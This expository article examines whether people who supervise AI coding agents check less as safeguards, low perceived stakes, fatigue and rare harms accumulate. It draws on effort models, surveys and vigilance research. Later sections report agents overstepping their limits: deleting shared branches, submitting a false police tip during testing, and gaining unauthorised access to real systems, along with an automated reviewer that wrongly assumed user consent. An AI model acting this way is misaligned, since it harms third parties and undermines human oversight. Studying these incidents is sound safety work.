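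Researchers can still test the theory if they decide beforehand which measures should change the target level of risk. Aschenbrenner and Biehl did this with brakes. In *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, Jackson (1991) designed a simulator experiment with 24 drivers that varied the fines for speeding and the cost of accidents. According to results published in 1994, higher speed limits and lower fines made people drive faster but not crash more often. Making accidents more costly greatly reduced crashes without changing speed.

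Wilde would predict the effect of accident costs, since costlier accidents should lower the target level of risk. The result for fines is harder to interpret. It fits Wilde's view that controlling one risky habit achieves little, but Wilde also counted speeding tickets among the costs that determine the target, so lower fines should have led to more crashes.

Hoyes and colleagues, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, proposed a narrower version of the claim, in which people may restore their old level of risk only where their own actions can cancel the change. In a simulator that allowed such adjustments, drivers more than made up for a change in risk on some measures of driving. Hoyes and colleagues count this as support, although a system that holds risk constant should return to its target, not overshoot it. Drivers may also accept risks in a simulator that they would avoid on a road, because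 nobody can be hurt.

### When a cost-benefit choice cancels the whole benefit

People can behave as though they had a fixed target level of risk without having one. This can happen in the effort model introduced earlier, in which a supervisor weighs expected losses against the cost of checking. Let D be the dollars still at risk per action after other safeguards have been applied (p × m × L in the earlier notation). Suppose the share of harmful actions the supervisor misses after e minutes of checking is exp(−ke). With k = 0.5 per minute, the supervisor catches about 39% of the remaining undetected harmful actions with each further minute.

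The supervisor chooses e to minimise

D × exp(−ke) + c × e

where c is the cost of a minute. The best choice is the point at which a little more checking saves exactly what it costs:

k × D × exp(−ke) = c

D × exp(−ke) is the expected loss that remains after checking. Dividing both sides by k gives

remaining loss = c/k

The remaining loss does not depend on D, so it is the same however good the other safeguards are. The safeguards change only the time spent checking, which is ln(kD/c)/k minutes.

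Suppose a minute of checking costs $1 and each action puts $20 at risk. The supervisor checks each action for 4.6 minutes and expects to lose $2. The company then adds an automated reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions, which reduces the amount at risk to $3.40. The supervisor now checks for only 1.1 minutes and still expects to lose $2. If the supervisor had kept checking for 4.6 minutes, the expected loss would have fallen to $0.34, so the reduced checking offsets 100% of the reviewer's benefit.

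The supervisor has still gained 3.5 minutes per action. The $2 is the point at which checking stops being worth the time, but an observer who saw only the losses might mistake it for the supervisor's target risk.

The pattern ends once less than $2 is at risk, because even the first moment of checking then costs more than it saves. If the reviewer missed only 5% of harmful actions, $1 would be at risk, the supervisor would not check, and the loss would be $1. Any further improvement in the reviewer would reduce the loss by as much as it reduced the amount at risk.

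Under the formula, while people are still checking, clearer prompts that doubled how fast the supervisor finds faults would raise k to 1 and halve the remaining loss to $1. If the supervisor bore twice the loss from each harmful action, half as many harmful actions would get through, but the expected loss would stay at $2. Jackson's drivers responded similarly when accidents became more costly.

All this depends on each minute of checking catching the same share of the remaining faults. In practice, people probably find the obvious faults first, and the rest take longer. One formula with this property is a miss rate of a/(a + e), where a is the number of minutes needed to catch half the faults. The best choice now satisfies

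D × a/(a + e)² = c

and the remaining loss is √(D × a × c). Because the loss depends on the square root of D, a safeguard that quarters the risk halves the loss. With unchanged care it would have quartered the loss, so a third of the expected benefit disappears.

Checking can also become more productive as it goes on. Suppose a reviewer can work through everything in ten minutes and has a miss rate of (1 − e/10)² after e minutes. The last few minutes remove a large share of the few remaining faults, so stopping early is costly. The next table shows all three cases for the reviewer that misses 17%, with $20 at risk, a cost of $1 per minute, and *a* = 1 minute.

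| Miss rate after e minutes | Minutes of checking, before and after | Expected loss, before and after | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−0.5e) | 4.6, then 1.1 | $2.00, then $2.00 | 100% |
| 1/(1 + e) | 3.5, then 0.8 | $4.47, then $1.84 | 29% |
| (1 − e/10)² | 7.5, then 0 | $1.25, then $3.40 | 307% |

The same safeguard can therefore remove most of the loss, change nothing or make matters worse, even though the supervisor makes the best available choice each time. Evans describes economic models in which a rational driver uses part of a safety improvement to save time and keeps the rest. This corresponds to the middle row, which is probably the most realistic case for reading code, but only an experiment that varied checking time could confirm that.

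Evans also doubted that drivers make such calculations. He argued that people who stroll to their cars are hardly weighing a few seconds against their lives once they start driving. Developers with a queue of agent actions to review have a clearer reason to save minutes, but to make the calculation they too would have to know roughly how much is at risk.

### Whether supervisors of agents could hold risk constant

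In *Do Safety Measures Really Work?*, McKenna (1985) listed what risk homeostasis requires. People must have a simple and accurate sense of accident risk, detect every change in it, and be able to compensate completely over time, and nothing must be able to stop them from compensating. People who supervise agents are unlikely to meet these requirements.

Detecting a change in risk is especially hard when harm is rare. Suppose a developer's agent takes 100 actions a day and 1 in 10,000 causes serious harm that nobody stops. Over a working year of 220 days, the developer should expect about 2.2 incidents. A new safeguard that halves the risk reduces this to 1.1. The chance of at most one incident in a year is 35% without the safeguard and 70% with it, so the developer can learn little from one such year about whether the risk has changed.

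Harm may also come to light late or fall on someone else. A security flaw in an agent's code might go unnoticed for months, and the customers whose data leaks may never learn which developer approved the change. Developers notice the effort of checking every day, so they have a constant reason to check less and only an occasional reason to check more. With such infrequent feedback about harm, their care could decline for months and jump after an incident without settling at any target level.

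Drivers get more feedback than this, from near misses and the feel of the road, but they can still learn to underestimate risk. *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage*, a study of age and gender differences among drivers, reviews evidence that young drivers who suffer no crash or penalty may come to regard risky driving as acceptable, perceiving less risk although the danger has not changed.

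Supervisors do get frequent feedback about small problems, such as failed tests and edits they have to undo. Evans argues that a high chance of a minor penalty, such as a $20 fine, influences drivers more than a tiny chance of death. If supervisors respond the same way, they will adjust their care to the faults that annoy them every day. A tool that fixes failed tests automatically might then make them less careful about everything, including leaks that the tool doesn't prevent. A safeguard against rare leaks might hardly change their behaviour.

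For compensation to be complete, people must also have been taking enough care that cutting back could offset the added protection. Supervisors who catch as few harmful actions as Anthropic's testers did could not cancel the benefit of a reviewer that misses 17% of such actions just by checking less. Even if they stopped checking, they would have to delegate about five times as much work of the same kind to bring total harm back to its old level. People may well delegate more when they feel protected, though a survey of developers found no link between the autonomy they gave agents and the safeguards they used.

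## Do people check less when a task seems low-stakes?

The effort model implies that a supervisor with less to lose should check less, and sometimes not at all. Checking less is therefore easier to defend when stakes are low than under the other three conditions that may reduce checking. But people respond to the stakes they perceive, and an agent can put far more at risk than the task suggests.

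### What the stakes consist of

The stakes of an action depend on four things:

- Severity is how much harm the action could do.
- Probability is how likely that harm is.
- Reversibility is whether someone can undo the harm, and at what cost.
- Who bears the loss affects how much of it the supervisor is likely to count.

Reversibility is easy to overrate, because someone has to notice the harm before undoing it. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that would cost $5,000 to recreate. Restoring it from a backup takes $50 worth of time, but the company keeps backups for only 30 days. If there is a 95% chance that someone notices within 30 days, the average loss is

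0.95 × $50 + 0.05 × $5,000 = $297.50

Most of this loss ($250) comes from the few cases in which nobody notices in time. A developer who thinks "we have backups" and estimates the loss at $50 underestimates it about sixfold. If the folder belongs to another team, the developer's estimate may be even lower.

People are often right to check trivial work less. If an agent writes a throwaway script to draw a chart, the worst likely outcome is a wrong chart. If the developer would notice the error immediately and could have the chart redrawn in two minutes, spending ten minutes reading the script would waste time.

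The reasoning fails when the developer misjudges the stakes. Developers often estimate the stakes when they hand over the task, before they know which commands the agent will run. The chart script is harmless if it only reads a spreadsheet. But if the agent first frees up disk space, it may delete files that matter, even though the task is still trivial.

### What developers say they do

Most developers say they supervise agents more carefully when the stakes are higher. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions and oversight, 70.1% said they watch an agent more closely when the work is important or risky. 76.6% said they check permission requests more carefully when the agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests.

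Only 30.8% of respondents said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Many of the rest may ignore the difference in stakes, but some may use agents only at work. Others may be equally careful in both places, with good reason, since an agent working on a hobby project may be able to reach the same passwords and private files.

Respondents were also more cautious about actions they could not undo. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, while 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files and 23.4% would never allow it. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete an entire drive, preferred to delete files by hand and relied on backups and version control.

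Read-only access is not always safe, because reading a file can expose a password, and a leak cannot be undone. Respondents recognised this danger when the question mentioned sensitive data, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to it. But a real permission prompt may show only the name of a configuration file, not the password inside.

Familiarity and controlled environments also affect how risky a request seems. Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they supervise an agent less once it has performed reliably. 82.2% were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

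A well-configured sandbox reduces both the actual and the perceived stakes, while familiarity with a permission prompt reduces only the perceived stakes. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests looked alike.

All these figures describe what people believe or are willing to say about themselves. Respondents chose from a list of answers, and few people would want to say they aren't careful with risky work. Their answers were also somewhat inconsistent, since 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.

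Important work can also come with deadlines that make it harder to find time for checking. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that with three hours to deliver, they would test that the agent's code worked and ship it without reading any of it. In the effort model, the best amount of checking depends on the ratio of what is at risk to how burdensome checking is. If an urgent release doubles both, the best amount of checking stays the same.

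### Developers in high-stakes work

A second survey suggests that people do not reliably check more closely when the stakes are high. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they do so often or very often for at least one type.

The sample included 65 developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

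Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of this group, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge.

Wu and colleagues found that the odds of approving without close review were about three times as high in the aware group. Heavy use of agents could explain part of this difference, because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. When the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had joined the survey, the odds were still 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8).

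Of the developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. An action can do harm that a code review would miss, such as deleting data or exposing a secret.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with closer review or more safeguards, and found that they did neither. Greater autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and was not associated with the use of safeguards in any of 110. If all developers were trying to hold risk at the same level, those who let agents do more should have taken more care elsewhere. But developers who accept more risk might both grant more autonomy and check less, so the result does not refute risk homeostasis.

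### How both surveys could be right

Salerno and colleagues asked people how their own care varies, while Wu and colleagues compared different people. Suppose a developer of medical software approves 40% of routine requests and 20% of risky ones without reading them, while a game developer approves 20% and 10%. Both are more careful with risky requests, but the medical developer is less careful than the game developer with both kinds.

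Wu and colleagues' results show some signs that people check less when a task seems low-stakes. Their respondents were least likely to approve requests without careful review when the requests were to read secrets or other sensitive files (21% often did so), and most likely when they were for access to the internet and outside tools (36%). They also gave agents high autonomy more often in testing (53%) than in planning (34%) or security and compliance (39%).

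Developers' general tendencies explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while the type of activity explained only 2.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes of each task. They also note that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project. With these agents, a developer who wants loose rules for tests and strict ones for a database has to remember to change the setting.

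There are several possible explanations for the surprising result about safety-critical work, apart from developers in such work being less careful.

Self-reports may be misleading. Someone who works on medical devices may have a stricter idea of "close review" and admit more readily to falling short. The survey also asked how often people approve actions without close review, not what share of actions they approve that way. A developer who skims 20 of 200 prompts a day might answer "often", while one who skims 5 of 10 might answer "sometimes".

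Selection may also have affected the results, because Wu and colleagues surveyed only people who currently use coding agents. If the most cautious developers of safety-critical systems refuse to use agents, those who do use them will be less cautious than their profession as a whole. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. This screening probably improved the data but may have removed some genuine respondents.

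Workload could produce the same pattern if people in high-stakes jobs have more to supervise. Half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree. The survey did not measure workload directly, so Wu and colleagues could not adjust for it.

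Cause and effect could also be reversed in the link with incidents, because a developer who approves actions carelessly may learn about incidents by causing one. Someone who works on a safety-critical system may have been thinking of harmless actions on a test copy, or may rely on colleagues to test everything again before release.

In the survey, developers who were more worried about the risks were more likely to take some precautions, such as removing sensitive details before writing a prompt, but no more likely to use safeguards. This counts against the assumption that people who know the stakes are high will read approval requests closely, though it does not show that high stakes make people careless.

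Confidence may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues cite research in which knowledge workers who were more confident in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. A confident user may agree that a mistake would be serious and still not check, because a mistake seems unlikely.

### Experiments that change what is at stake

Experiments can avoid the selection problem by assigning people to higher or lower stakes at random. The experiments below tested how people use AI advice on short questions, so they provide only indirect evidence of how people supervise agents.

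Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a model of the choice between accepting an AI's answer and working one out. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working out the answer takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

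The last term is the value of the effort divided by how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one. Because of this term, a person may sensibly accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are. Suppose the person would be right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, and the effort is worth $2. If $10 depends on the answer, the threshold is 0.9 − 2/10 = 70%, so the person should accept the AI's answer. The threshold reaches 80% when $20 depends on the answer, and above that the person should do the work. At $100, for example, the threshold is 88%.

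Higher stakes should therefore make people rely less on the AI. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that the AI almost always got wrong. Participants could type "I don't know", much as a supervisor who does not understand a command can decline to approve it.

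In three of the experiments, with about 2,500 participants in total, the researchers varied both access to AI advice and the stakes. When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer.

| How participants received advice and learned the stakes | Correct without AI or stakes | Correct with AI, no stakes | Correct with AI and stakes | Declined to answer with AI, without and with stakes |
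|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, stakes explained once | 28% | 10% | 17% | 1%, 2% |
| Advice on request, reminder at every question | 28% | 11% | 16% | 2%, 8% |
| Advice always shown, reminder at every question | 27% | 7% | 14% | 1%, 7% |

Participants asked for less advice when money depended on the answer. In the first experiment in the table, for example, they sought it on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. The stakes recovered only about a third of the accuracy that participants lost through access to bad advice. Even with money at stake, participants who had the AI's answer were much less willing to admit ignorance than without AI, when between 17% and 41% of answers were refusals to guess.

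Participants could gain or lose at most 60 cents, and larger stakes might have had a larger effect. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that their results may not hold when the advice is usually right, as it is with a good coding agent. Participants had little reason to suspect that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong.

A larger effect appeared when people also got feedback on their performance. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people seven reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that confidently gave wrong answers to some of them. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." In one experiment with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right.

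When people in this group consulted the assistant, they rejected its wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted correct advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show how much of this came from the money. Payment makes a mistake more costly, while feedback shows people that the assistant makes mistakes, so they think one is more likely. People supervising agents rarely get feedback so quickly. Even with both payment and feedback, people followed the wrong advice more than half the time.

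Shaw and Nave also tested a time limit, which makes careful work harder but doesn't change the consequences of a mistake. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced the accuracy of people working without AI from 47% to 33%. But people who consulted the assistant followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). They may already have been checking so little that the limit made little difference.

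An employer can also reward people for using their own judgement. Holstein and colleagues had 180 participants identify blurred images with the help of an AI's suggestions. One group received a fixed payment for each correct answer. Another received half as much, plus a bonus for each correct answer when they chose to solve the image themselves. The second group accepted 13% of suggestions without trying to solve the image, compared with 51% in the first.

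However, accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many participants collected the bonus by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's answer. This happened 45% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. Some may have agreed with the AI, but others said they did it for the money.

A third group could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI had low confidence. Their accuracy rose to 65.3% overall, and from 50% to 57% on images that people usually identify better than the AI. They also finished fewer images in the time allowed. A company that pays supervisors for every prompt they open could get the same useless checks that the first bonus produced.

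### Small tasks with large consequences

A supervisor who is careful whenever the stakes seem high can still miss an action whose stakes are hidden. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code, some kept on each developer's own computer and others on a server the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

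The request was vague, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Deleting an old local branch mainly affects its owner, while deleting shared branches can destroy colleagues' work. Yet the commands look alike. In Git, `git branch -D old-login` deletes a local branch and `git push origin --delete old-login` deletes the shared one. A developer who thinks of the task as housekeeping could easily approve either.

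In this case, the developer misjudged how severe the loss could be, whether it could be reversed and who would bear it, because they judged the request rather than how the agent might interpret it. The developer could avoid the problem by naming the branches or by asking the agent to list what it plans to delete before it deletes anything.

Automated reviewers can make a similar mistake. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewer had let through and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

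Calling a task a test can also mislead people about its stakes. In July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of those pages contained a real police form.

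Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

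Neither report shows that anyone at Anthropic checked less because this was a test, so the incident is not evidence of risk compensation. It does show why a test needs the same assessment of stakes as other work. The false tip would have reached nobody on a copy of the website, but on the live site it could have wasted detectives' time or given a grieving family false hope.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left an environment for cybersecurity tests connected to the internet. Some of Anthropic's models then gained unauthorised access to real systems. At least some of the people involved presumably thought the environment was isolated. If so, they underestimated the stakes, but this doesn't show that they would have watched more closely had they known.

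Some remedies do not depend on anyone judging the stakes correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated monitor that, when a model unexpectedly gets internet access during a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the police incident, Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

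### When small risks add up

A supervisor can also judge each action correctly as very unlikely to do harm and still ignore a substantial total. Suppose a developer approves 200 actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000. The expected loss is

200 × (1/10,000) × $50,000 = $1,000

This is $5 per action. A developer who rounds 1 in 10,000 down to zero leaves out the whole $1,000.

Checking every action is worthwhile only if the checks catch enough of the harmful ones. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions with a total expected loss of $1,000, and each check takes a minute of the developer's time, worth $1. Checking all 200 costs $200, so it saves money only if the developer catches more than 20% of the harmful actions. A 60% catch rate would prevent $600 of the expected loss, but the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers would prevent only $136.

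A developer who checks none of the 200 actions has a 98% chance of avoiding any loss, and so learns little about such a rare risk from experience. The risk is easier to see across a whole company. If 50 developers each approve 200 such actions, the company faces an expected loss of $50,000 and a 63% chance of at least one incident.

Adding up small risks does not always make checking worthwhile. If each harmful action would cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, a check with a 60% catch rate would cost $1 and save only 30 cents of expected loss, whether the developer does it once or 200 times. The total still matters for measures that protect against all 200 actions at once. The expected loss across those actions is now $100. If the developer could prevent 80% of it by spending 30 minutes restricting the agent's access, the restriction would save $80 for $30 worth of time.

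## Do people check less when tired or asked too often?

A supervisor can judge the stakes correctly and still check less as requests pile up. Vendors and researchers call this approval fatigue, a term that covers at least four different effects:

- The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a monitoring task goes on.
- Habituation, introduced earlier, is a weakening response to a repeated signal.
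- The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.
- A compliance budget is the limited effort people are willing to spend on security demands that interrupt their work.

None of these is risk compensation in the strict sense, because none requires people to feel better protected. A tired developer with no sandbox or automated reviewer may approve a bad command despite knowing exactly how much damage such a command could do. The prevalence effect comes closest to a change in perceived risk, since people learn that targets are rare, but it also appears when people search for letters on a screen and nothing is at risk.

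### Watching for a long time

Research on vigilance began with British radar operators in the Second World War, who flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay looking for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written for people who design the work of tank crews, describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced this decline in a laboratory.

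Mackworth's participants watched a pointer that moved one step every second around a blank dial. They had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later studies of other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) reports that one task produces a decline within three minutes.

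Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes fully restored performance. Another group saw a second display of an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert then and to expect more skips, but they did no better. This suggests that lapses on a long watch do not come from thinking the danger is low. The evidence is modest because participants had little reason to believe that a real aircraft was in danger.

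Another group received a telephone call after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the improvement to the interruption rather than the encouragement. The call provided both, so this group's results alone cannot show which one caused the improvement.

A falling catch rate does not reveal what has gone wrong. Suppose a developer starts the day by refusing 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and later refuses only 60% of the harmful ones. The share of harmless requests that the developer now refuses gives a clue to the cause:

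- If it has risen to 24%, the developer has lost sensitivity, which means that harmful and harmless requests have become harder to tell apart.
- If it has fallen to 3%, the developer can tell them apart as well as before but wants stronger evidence before refusing. Psychologists call this a stricter criterion.
- If it has fallen to 7.5%, the developer may be judging as well as before but approving a quarter of the requests without looking.

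Signal detection theory, the standard method for separating these causes, measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The developer starts with a d′ of 2.1. It falls to 1.0 when requests become harder to tell apart and stays at 2.1 under a stricter criterion. When the developer skips a quarter of the requests, d′ comes out at 1.7, which looks like a partial loss of sensitivity even though the developer's judgement has not changed.

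Vigilance researchers have argued about this since the 1960s. Klein and Feltmate find that people regularly adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal as a watch goes on, but whether they also lose sensitivity remains in dispute. A 1995 meta-analysis found lost sensitivity in most of 138 experimental conditions. Critics replied that when people raise almost no false alarms to begin with, a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity. When other researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for lapses, the evidence pointed to people having stopped responding rather than to lost sensitivity. A stricter criterion and lost sensitivity are also hard to tell apart in logs of agent use, because users refuse so few requests of any kind.

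The clock test is more like watching an agent on auto-approve than answering permission prompts. In the test, a skipped step is gone in a second, so anyone who looks away misses it. A developer watching auto-approved actions scroll past must likewise interrupt in time, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review of why people fall for online deception, also recommends caution in applying findings from such laboratory tasks elsewhere, partly because the tasks are dull and undemanding.

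### Seeing the same warning again

Habituation can begin early in a session. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them computer security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling with further repetition. It dropped less for warnings whose appearance changed between viewings.

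A later study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), also measured what people did, because a weaker brain response to a familiar picture might only mean that people recognise it faster. In the laboratory, attention to warnings fell over a five-day working week and partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps heeded warnings about the permissions each app requested less over time, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings changed in appearance.

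Changing how a warning looks does not change the danger or add protection, so the smaller decline is good evidence that repetition was part of the cause. The overnight recovery is weaker evidence, because rest would also help someone who was tired.

Agents' permission prompts keep the same box and buttons while the command inside changes. Users may stop paying attention when they see the familiar box, before they have read the new command. These experiments did not test that kind of prompt.

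### When harmful requests are rare

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for targets in a series of images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

These tasks resemble reviewing prompts more than the clock test does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical scan remains in view until the expert moves on, so looking away briefly doesn't cause the expert to miss a tumour. Breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, as well as students in laboratories.

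People appear to miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's willingness to report one dropped by 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity (their ability to tell targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

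Some of this shift is sensible. When harmful requests are rarer, a doubtful request is more likely to be harmless, so even a careful reviewer should want stronger evidence before refusing it. The catch rate then falls even if the reviewer is paying just as much attention. Whether the reviewer has gone too far depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one.

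Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies that told people after each answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Agent users get a weaker form of this feedback when they approve a request and nothing breaks. If it works as it does in search experiments, each harmless approval makes the next refusal a little less likely. But feedback can help in other settings. In Mackworth's experiments, it reduced or removed the decline over time.

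Boredom may explain more of the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, than researchers had assumed. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people complete 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the low-prevalence group. The study relies on self-reports, and its 10% target rate is probably higher than the rate of problems most agent users face. But if the result holds, rare targets and long sessions both make people miss more by giving them little reason to keep looking.

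The test closest to office work comes from Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock's *Hacking the Human* (2018), which gave participants 300 simulated emails to handle, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock conclude that when automation removes most attacks, people become worse at catching those that remain, which they call the prevalence paradox.

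Someone comparing only the catch rates before and after a company installed a filter could mistake that loss for risk compensation. But people compensate only for protection they know about, whereas the prevalence effect depends on how often they see harmful messages, so it could lower the catch rate even of employees who have never heard of the filter. More reliable agents should have the same effect because they make fewer harmful requests.

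### How much checking people will put up with

Even rested, alert people can decide that they have been asked too often. Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. In *The Compliance Budget*, they argue that employees weigh the effort of following each rule against its benefits to themselves and the company, and that they will only put in so much effort, so a pointless demand leaves them less willing to comply with a useful one later.

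Seventeen interviews can suggest that such a limit exists but cannot measure it. The idea explains why some people stop checking all at once, whereas tiredness would cause a gradual decline. A developer who has put up with interruptions for a week might turn on auto-approve on Monday morning, despite being rested after the weekend.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. These users accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. That fits a compliance budget better than risk compensation, since they did not think they were safe. Because the study started from reported problems, it cannot show how often auto-approve leads to a problem.

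Fatigue and impatience also make approvals a poor guide to what users want. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A tool that turned every repeated approval into a standing permission could treat approvals given out of fatigue as preferences.

### Evidence from people who review agents' work

Few studies follow the same people as they review agents' work over weeks or months. The largest, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), uses public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed sets of changes that a project can accept or reject) from coding agents. The data contained 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

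Reviewers approved 30.1% of agents' pull requests in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Their average number of code comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not simply growing more lenient.

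Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, mainly because approvals rose as comments fell. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find nothing wrong have less to comment on. The agents received updates during the period, and the study didn't measure code quality. Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience mattered more than the passage of time, but the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience as the months pass. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably time in a queue.

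Controlled experiments can hold the quality of the agent's actions constant, but the published ones are short. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that were overreach, to the person. People in a third group set their own rules in advance.

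| How the group supervised | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| Asked about ten actions chosen by a model | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Asked according to their own rules | 10.9 on average | 67% | about 40% |

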